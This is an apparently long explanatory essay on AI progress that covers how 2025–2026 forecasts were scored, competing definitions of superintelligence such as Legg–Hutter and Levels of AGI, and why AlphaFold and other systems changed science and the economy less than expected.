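In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored his own and other people's recent forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
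| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

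Few people foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

As in 2022, one forecast became outdated almost as people were making it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the best AI could complete software tasks about an hour and a half long with 80 percent reliability. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI passed three hours that April.

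Todd's scoring probably exaggerates the general error. He checked forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when those that AI had already exceeded counted as misses but those it might fall short of were still undecided. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may yet prove too high. The misses also aren't independent, because the same few models caused most of them. And forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

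### Why the forecasts went wrong

Many respondents seem to have chosen a round number that sounded reasonable. Of the 32 medians from 2016, 15 were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. This also helps explain why the expected order was so poor, since about half the milestones shared a forecast year and so couldn't be ranked against each other.

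Alexander compares this habit with Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Respondents' dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if they always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years. Round-number answers can also look accurate by luck, because a person who always says "six years" will be right once, when the event is six years away.

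Respondents' answers depended on how the question was worded, which supports the view that many had no settled opinion. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of them for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the other half how probable this was by certain fixed years. The first wording gave an answer of 17 years and the second 34 years. The combined answer was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

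Forecasters also gave too little weight to trends. In early 2025 Todd could see that progress had sped up the year before, but he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months, it reaches 32 percent after two years. Someone who notices only the first rise, from 2 to 4, and adds two points every six months will expect 10 percent. The doubling has to stop before 100 percent, but by then the forecast is far too low.

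A forecast based on a trend can fail when someone suddenly spends much more on the problem. Levy blamed his error on not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up Go. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and hardware alone could raise its Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. A reader of *The Mystery of Go* had noted this uncertainty in 2014, writing that ten years seemed likely but research budgets for Go were very small. Another reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, but added that this wouldn't match the best existing programs.

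Some apparent forecasting errors are disagreements about whether or when a milestone was reached. The StarCraft question specified a program that sees only a video of the screen, and AlphaStar did not meet that condition. The quicksort question described a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, but language models had already seen quicksort in their training data. Scorers who checked the 2016 survey in early 2023 disagreed about whether ChatGPT could write a good school essay. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that several language milestones may have been feasible by 2022 without anyone having tested a model on them. The measured error of a forecast can therefore change by several years depending on who scores it.

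These problems may make AI harder to forecast than other subjects. According to figures Alexander cites, predictions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 for all questions. But the AI sample had only 56 questions, and they may have been harder.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated how long programs needed to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans.

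| Task | Beginner to superhuman | Further progress, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 38 years | 13 years, to perfect play |
| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | More than 30 years | At least 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level only | About 2 years |

The end dates are debatable. The date for checkers is the year Tinsley withdrew. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) uses an indirect argument. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, which is odds of about 8 to 1. On an Elo scale, odds multiply, so if the earlier version had won only 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, or odds of about 1 to 8, AlphaGo Zero would be his equal. Since the earlier version won all three, AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly better. This reasoning depends on one scale fitting every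 player. Attacks on KataGo later showed that this is false in some cases, but it is a reasonable assumption for players who are all trying to play good Go.

AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, less time than game programs took to go from beginner to champion. The range for image classifiers is also narrower, so the shorter time doesn't prove that progress in vision was ten times as fast.

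Decades of slow improvement can look like a sudden jump to people who watch only the top players. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee Sedol in five months. The best professionals are close together in strength compared with the whole human range, so a program that improves quickly soon passes them.

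### Whether progress stops at human level

Chess engines and AlphaGo's successors kept improving after people could no longer seriously compete with them. This supports the argument that human ability is not a natural limit for machines. Nothing in the rules of Go makes improvement harder at the level of the best human player.

One objection is that the list of milestones includes only tasks on which machines did overtake people, so it can't show how often they stall below human level. The games also had advantages that many other tasks lack. Their scoring stays valid however strong the players become, and a program can generate as many new games as it needs. When AlphaStar learned only by imitating people, it stayed well below the best players. Image classifiers face a related limit. People write the labels used to score them, so a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

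Other ceilings exist, but they aren't at human level. Perfect play limits checkers programs and leaves little room above a player like Tinsley. The precision of laboratory measurements limits how high AlphaFold and its rivals can score. How far a machine can exceed people therefore depends on how much room the task leaves and on whether something other than human judgement can recognise a better answer. Mathematics meets the second condition because machines can check proofs. Simon remarked in 1957 that this needed only a simple algorithm, and that the hard part was discovering a proof.

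## Why these systems were not called superintelligent

In 1965, about 20 years after computers became better than people at arithmetic, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" excluded calculators and any program that could only play chess. Later definitions of superintelligence also required breadth, so AI researchers could call Deep Blue or AlphaFold superhuman at a task without calling it superintelligent.

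### What the definitions require

Good wanted his definition to cover every intellectual activity because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). A chess program can't start such a process. But the argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so Good's definition is broader than necessary unless designing machines turns out to require most other intellectual abilities too.

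In an earlier essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) required a superintelligence to outperform the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". The book's slightly looser definition is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), a critique of such definitions. The paper also quotes Bostrom's remark that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. Bostrom thought machines would raise further profound issues only once they had enough general intelligence to replace people across the board.

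Wilks (2019), an AI researcher who criticises Bostrom on other points, agrees with him that the definition of superintelligence has to mention many domains, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones. He adds that speed can't be enough by itself, since very fast calculators have existed for decades.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
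| Bostrom, 2009 | Every significant cognitive domain | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large groups of experts |

The newer definitions allow a few gaps, but the most recent one sets a much higher standard of comparison. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a system that only matched human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence, even though it might not be superhuman at any single task. They exclude AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one task, so they evidently care more about breadth than about the size of the advantage.

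### A chess program and 99 other tasks

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The overall score is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀,

where s is the score on a task, w is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1. If the tasks count equally, each weight is 0.01. A perfect chess program that can do nothing else scores 1 on chess and 0 on the rest, so its overall score is 0.01. A person who scores 0.5 on every task gets 0.5.

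The program's score equals the weight given to chess. It would score 0.1 if chess made up a tenth of the test, and would overtake the person only if chess made up more than half. The weights also depend on how the tester divides the tasks. If the tester replaced chess with 20 chess variants and still counted every task equally, a program that was perfect at all 20 would score 20/119, or about 0.17.

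An average also lets strengths make up for gaps. A system that scored 1 on 60 tasks and 0 on the other 40 would average 0.6 and beat the person, although it couldn't do 40 of the tasks at all. It would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires an advantage in virtually every domain. The two approaches agree about the chess program but can disagree about a system with a more mixed set of abilities. (Whether 100 narrow programs together would count as one broad system is a separate question.)

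### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extended this kind of weighted average to infinitely many tasks. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
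- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
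- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 would answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows the simpler rule.

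Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, because chess has only a small weight in the measure and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. If an environment rewarded pressing one of two buttons, that learner would soon find the right one, while Deep Blue would not. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but people would have to rework Deep Blue.

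Nobody can compute Deep Blue's exact score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. A more serious problem is that the measure gives complex environments very little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, its weight would be about 10^(−301). Medicine and scientific research are presumably more complex still, so being superhuman at them would add almost nothing to the score either.

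The weights also depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs whose length K measures. Suppose someone designs a machine on which the single digit 0 is a complete description of chess against a particular opponent, and every other program has to start with a 1. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most one half. A program that always won at chess would score at least as well as an agent that was perfect at everything else but always lost at chess. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

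*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity as a reason for these weights. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a loose guide and mention that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. A chess program would still rank low under most such changes, since only a contrived choice of weights would raise its rank.

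### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately rather than combining them in a single score. A system counts as general only if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The 2025 revision of their grid renames the fourth level from "virtuoso" to "exceptional" but keeps Deep Blue and AlphaGo at that level.

| Level | Narrow systems | General systems |
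|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be a superintelligence) |

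The right-hand column is badly out of date because the revision kept the chatbot ratings from September 2023. The left-hand column still shows that a narrow system can reach the top level without becoming more general. AlphaFold is in the same row as a superintelligence, but it would not move to the right-hand column however accurately it predicted protein structures.

The calculator's place is hard to justify, because it outperforms every human at arithmetic, which should put it at level 5. Morris and colleagues say that a definition of general AI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, yet the most obvious difference between a calculator and Stockfish is how they work. They describe the placements as approximate.

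They also leave "general" partly undefined. They don't list the tasks a general system must master or say how many it may fail, though they expect the required share to be very high and probably below 100 percent.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A narrow system can be extremely skilled without being good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Developers can improve a system's skill at one task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, but neither necessarily makes the system better at anything new.

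Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with good responses to them. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, because a game can supply unlimited data. It would still fail in a situation unlike any it had stored.

Deep Blue's skill came mainly from what people built into it, and OpenAI Five's came from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games, while a person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000. AlphaGo Zero would win every game against a strong human player, but the human is a far more efficient learner, measured by the number of games played.

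AlphaZero is a harder case because one algorithm learned three games. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, called it "potentially generalizable", unlike Deep Blue, but still a long way from general intelligence. Chollet wrote the same year that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

Efficiency in acquiring skills may be only part of what people mean by intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to such efficiency but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Efficiency also matters less for superintelligence than for intelligence in general. A machine that outperformed people in virtually all domains would meet Bostrom's definition even if it had needed a million times as much training as a person. Chollet's measure is more useful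 for predicting how a system will handle a task its developers did not prepare it for.

### Has the bar moved?

Some people suspect that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" after each success in AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", a remark Bostrom quotes with some sympathy. In the late 1950s, several experts wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

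In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Such a program, he wrote, might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis remembers finding this far-fetched even at the time. After Deep Blue proved him wrong, Hofstadter's reaction was "so what?", according to Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*. He said we could learn nothing from the machine about how people play chess.

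Hofstadter had predicted that only a machine with general intelligence could win at chess, and Deep Blue won without it. His prediction was wrong, but he hadn't necessarily changed his standard. He wanted AI to explain human thought, and he had moved away from the field early in his career because most of it had other aims.

Other researchers made the same mistake for understandable reasons. In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that people need for chess, including planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that people need these abilities but points out that a machine can win without them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must be good at learning and can be expected to learn other things well too. A chess program gives us no reason to expect this, because its programmers did the learning.

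Suppose a machine with general intelligence is 50 times as likely to beat everyone at chess as a machine without it. A win then raises the odds that the machine has general intelligence by a factor of 50. If special-purpose programs turn out to be just as likely to win, the factor falls to 1 and a win is no evidence of general intelligence. Someone who stops being impressed by chess for this reason has learned that winning doesn't require general intelligence.

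The dates support this reply. Lyre writes that chess had lost its prestige as a test of machine intelligence by the 1990s, when almost all experts expected a computer to win. Good had also required breadth 32 years before Deep Blue's victory, so nobody added that requirement to exclude Deep Blue. The definition of superintelligence has become stricter in another way, since Good compared his machine with any one person and Genewein and colleagues compare theirs with large groups of experts, but Deep Blue and AlphaFold don't meet Good's definition either.

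The weakness of this reply is that a critic could use it after every milestone. If critics treat each task as weak evidence once a machine masters it, no result could ever count in favour of general ability. A fair critic therefore has to say in advance what would count. Morris and colleagues suggest a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Developers couldn't build a special-purpose program for each task without knowing the tasks in advance.

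### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant systems" for AI systems that far exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. This definition fits Deep Blue, but her main examples are chatbots, which are much more general. She warns that people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superintelligent may be caught off guard.

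Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this into an argument against ranking all intelligences on one line. They think of intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many goals and environments, and no single correct way to divide or weight them. Any overall score is therefore arbitrary, because equally plausible weights could give a very different one. They prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. They would drop the usual sequence from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence.

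They also argue that people shouldn't infer too much from a single result. A high score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability in a machine, even if such scores correlate with other abilities in people. One bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. KataGo's failure against the ring trick is a mistake of this kind.

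One possible defence of a single scale is Chollet's comparison with physical fitness. No one factor determines how fit someone is, but people who do well on one physical test tend to do well on others, so it is useful to call some people fitter than others. This works for humans because they have similar bodies. It works less well for machines, since a motorcycle would beat every sprinter but couldn't do a sit-up.

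A better reply is that Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale. In the test with 100 tasks, a system that scored 0.9 on everything would beat a person who scored 0.5 on everything, whatever the weights. If the system scored 0 on five of the tasks, those five would have to make up more than 44 percent of the test for the person to score higher. The choice of weights matters much less when one side is better at nearly everything than when each side is better at many things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

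Their argument is more damaging to claims about the middle of the supposed scale, such as that a chatbot with many strengths and gaps is "about as intelligent as a human". It also raises a problem for Bostrom's definition, because someone still has to decide what counts as a domain and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from the human brain. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from their objection to a single scale, because a system's abilities could be very uneven and still exceed human ability at every task.

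## Why the effects on science and the economy were limited

An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now. A machine can outperform everyone at a task and still change little if the task is worth little, is a small part of a longer process, or is one that people already do nearly as well as possible. People may also still have to decide what to ask the machine and what to do with its answer.

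### Tasks with little economic weight

Chess, Go and poker are contests, so a better player mostly takes wins from somebody else. Stronger programs give people pleasure and help them train, but they produce little that anyone outside the game needs.

An activity's share of total spending roughly limits how much the economy can gain when the activity becomes cheaper. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If Americans spent $300 million a year on some activity, making it free would save them 0.001 percent of that output.

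Protein structures are more useful than chess games, but determining them was never a large industry. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of a single experimental structure at around $100,000 or more. Excluding near-duplicates and a few special cases, laboratories deposited about 61,600 structures in the public archive between 2017 and early 2024, or about 8,500 a year. At $100,000 each, that is $850 million a year worldwide. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing one drug can cost $2.6 billion, enough to pay for about three years of structures.

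Nearly all the research time that AlphaFold is said to have saved is time that no one would have spent. Google DeepMind's *Impact stories* says that the AlphaFold database has potentially saved hundreds of millions of years of research. A figure of that size follows if each of the 200 million predicted structures would have taken a laboratory a year or more. But laboratories had determined only about 130,000 different structures in five decades, and at $100,000 each, 200 million would have cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid. AlphaFold's value therefore depends on what biologists can do with the predictions.

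### Speeding up one step

Suppose a task takes up a fraction p of the time a project needs, and a machine does that task s times as fast. The other work takes as long as before, so the total time falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s, and

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Speeding up one task in a project can save no more than the time that task used to take. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If the task takes up 5 percent of a 100-week project, a machine ten times as fast as a person shortens the project to 95.5 weeks, a speed-up of 1.047 times. Making the machine another 100,000 times faster, or a million times as fast as a person, saves only another half a week and raises the speed-up to 1.053 times.

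| Task's share of the time | Speed-up if the task is ten times as fast | Speed-up if the task is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 20 |

Economists use a similar rule for costs. The fraction of time saved in the formula is p × (1 − 1/s), and when this is small, the overall gain is about the same size. With costs in place of time, the rule becomes

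gain in productivity ≈ share of total cost × proportional cost saving.

If a task makes up 5 percent of costs and becomes 90 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 4.5 percent. Economists usually credit the economy-wide version of this calculation to Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate.

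The rule is simple, but people can disagree widely about the numbers to put into it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions one estimate that AI as a whole will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and another that it will add 0.7.

Both formulas also assume people keep doing the same mix of tasks. When a step becomes cheap, people often do much more of it, as meteorologists did with arithmetic after ENIAC. When that happens, the step's old share of costs understates the benefit.

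### Models with bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits the output of a whole process, no matter how fast the other steps become. Economists also call such tasks weak links. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, a failure that good engines couldn't make up for.

Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a model of economic growth. Leaving out some details, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

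Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

If σ is one half, both exponents are −1. With ten equally important tasks, scaled so that total output starts at 1, the formula becomes

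Y = 10 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀).

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. If machines provide unlimited output of one of ten equal tasks, total output rises from 1 to 1.11. It reaches 2 with five tasks automated, 5 with eight and 10 with nine. The first automated task adds 11 percent and the ninth doubles output, so the same superhuman machine adds far more to output in an economy that has already automated most other tasks.

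Jones and Tonetti fitted their full model to American data and simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks industries had automated each year.

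Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones's model assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks. It forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do. The objection is weaker for narrow systems, because a system like AlphaFold can't take over the next step in a biologist's work when that step becomes the bottleneck.

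### Limited room for improvement

A calculator gets the same answer as a careful person, only faster and more cheaply. Even perfect play in checkers would have been only slightly better than that of Marion Tinsley, the world champion.

Human chess had room for improvement, but less of it was in the opening than the engines' ratings suggest. AlphaZero learned the game without human examples, yet Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that during training it discovered and regularly played the 12 most common human openings. People had evidently already found many of the good openings. The engines' enormous lead comes mostly from accurate calculation later in the game, which people can't learn from them as easily as a new opening. Backgammon and Go players had more to learn about openings, since TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero both departed from some of the usual human ones.

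Predicted structures of single proteins are already about as accurate as experimental ones, so for many purposes biologists would learn little more from a program that halved the remaining error.

### Choosing the question and checking the answer

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

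Hill and Stein describe Andrea Pauli's years of work on how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had shown that Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, was essential, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold then provided a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer. They tested the idea experimentally and published the result in 2024. The prediction was probably indispensable, but Pauli still had to find the problem and do the experiments.

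Checking takes time even when a system is usually right. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. At that rate, a protein of 300 amino acids, all placed with that confidence, would have about 30 out of place, and no one could tell which from the confidence scores. These errors matter to someone designing a drug to fit one small pocket, though not to someone who only wants to know the protein's general shape.

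### AlphaFold in the laboratory

Biologists adopted AlphaFold quickly, though estimates of how many use it vary. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and that more than 200,000 have incorporated parts of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that 218,000 papers have done the latter, but they found only about 41,000 that directly cite one of the three main AlphaFold publications. Most of the 218,000 must therefore cite AlphaFold only indirectly, through other papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their method probably overstates everyday use.

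*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5 percent of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists declined between 2022 and 2024, probably because simpler versions and tutorials made computer scientists' help less necessary.

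AlphaFold hasn't replaced laboratory work. Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited structures at the same rate or slightly faster after its release, and that leading journals kept publishing them. Biologists often use the predictions to make experiments easier. To interpret X-ray data, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time when no similar experimental structure existed, and about 10 percent of the time when one did.

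To measure AlphaFold's effects, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on it with other structural biologists, matched by earlier career. Sun and colleagues measured how often laboratories studied a novel protein, meaning one with no close relative already in the archive, and compared this with the trend before AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of researchers, following 546,646 well-documented proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent of the proteins in the catalogue they used already had an experimental structure when DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021, so AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about that group. The others gained a detailed structure for the first time. If research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth after the release is AlphaFold's effect.

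| Study | Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Experimental structures per adopter | 45–49 percent more |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Papers per adopter | 2.5 percent more |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of projects' structures that were novel, late 2024 | 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend |
| Hill and Stein | Papers on proteins without an earlier structure, relative to the rest | 16–25 percent more, reaching 35–40 percent in 2024 |
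| Hill and Stein | Early drug tests on the same proteins, relative to the rest | No clear change |

The first figure could be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein found. If adopters produced a fifth of all structures and AlphaFold had raised their output by 47 percent, the total should have risen by about 7 percent, which could be too small to notice in the data. But the figure may instead reflect that productive biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, as another study that Hill and Stein cite found. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that matching can't rule this out. They work for the Innovation Growth Lab, which discloses in *AI in science AlphaFold 2* that Google DeepMind supported the research, though the lab kept control of the methods.

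Hill and Stein's comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who chose to use the tool. Research on the two groups of proteins had followed similar trends before 2021, and papers about the newly predicted proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers about the others. But this result only measures a difference between the two groups. Some of the extra papers may have replaced papers on familiar proteins, so AlphaFold may have changed what biologists study more than how much they discover.

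Sun and colleagues found a similar change of direction. The share of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins for which its predictions are confident, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The finding is also evidence against the worry that AI trained on existing data will push scientists towards subjects they already know well.

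The effects weaken further from the laboratory. Papers that build on AlphaFold are about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical research. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such effect when they compared researchers or laboratories instead of papers. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the overall effect on applied innovation moderate and mixed.

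### From structures to drugs

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. An early step in finding one is to test which of many molecules bind to the protein. Knowing the protein's structure helps because chemists can first use a computer to discard molecules that don't fit. Hill and Stein therefore expected more of these tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed. Through 2024 they found no clear increase, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

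A likely explanation, according to Hill and Stein, is that companies don't yet know what the newly revealed proteins do. Before a company spends money on testing molecules, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes long experiments on cells and animals. Basic research of this kind has increased for these proteins, so drug research may follow. The evidence is against another explanation, that biologists had already determined the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. A research programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them.

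A promising molecule then has to pass trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) figures for how long each phase takes and how many drugs pass.

| Phase | What it tests | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70 percent |
| 2 | Signs of benefit and side effects, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33 percent |
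| 3 | Benefit and safety, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30 percent |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass phase 3. Bilodeau reports that the whole process, including the research before the trials, can take up to 15 years. If better predictions cut one year from a 15-year process, the speed-up would be 15/14, or about 1.07.

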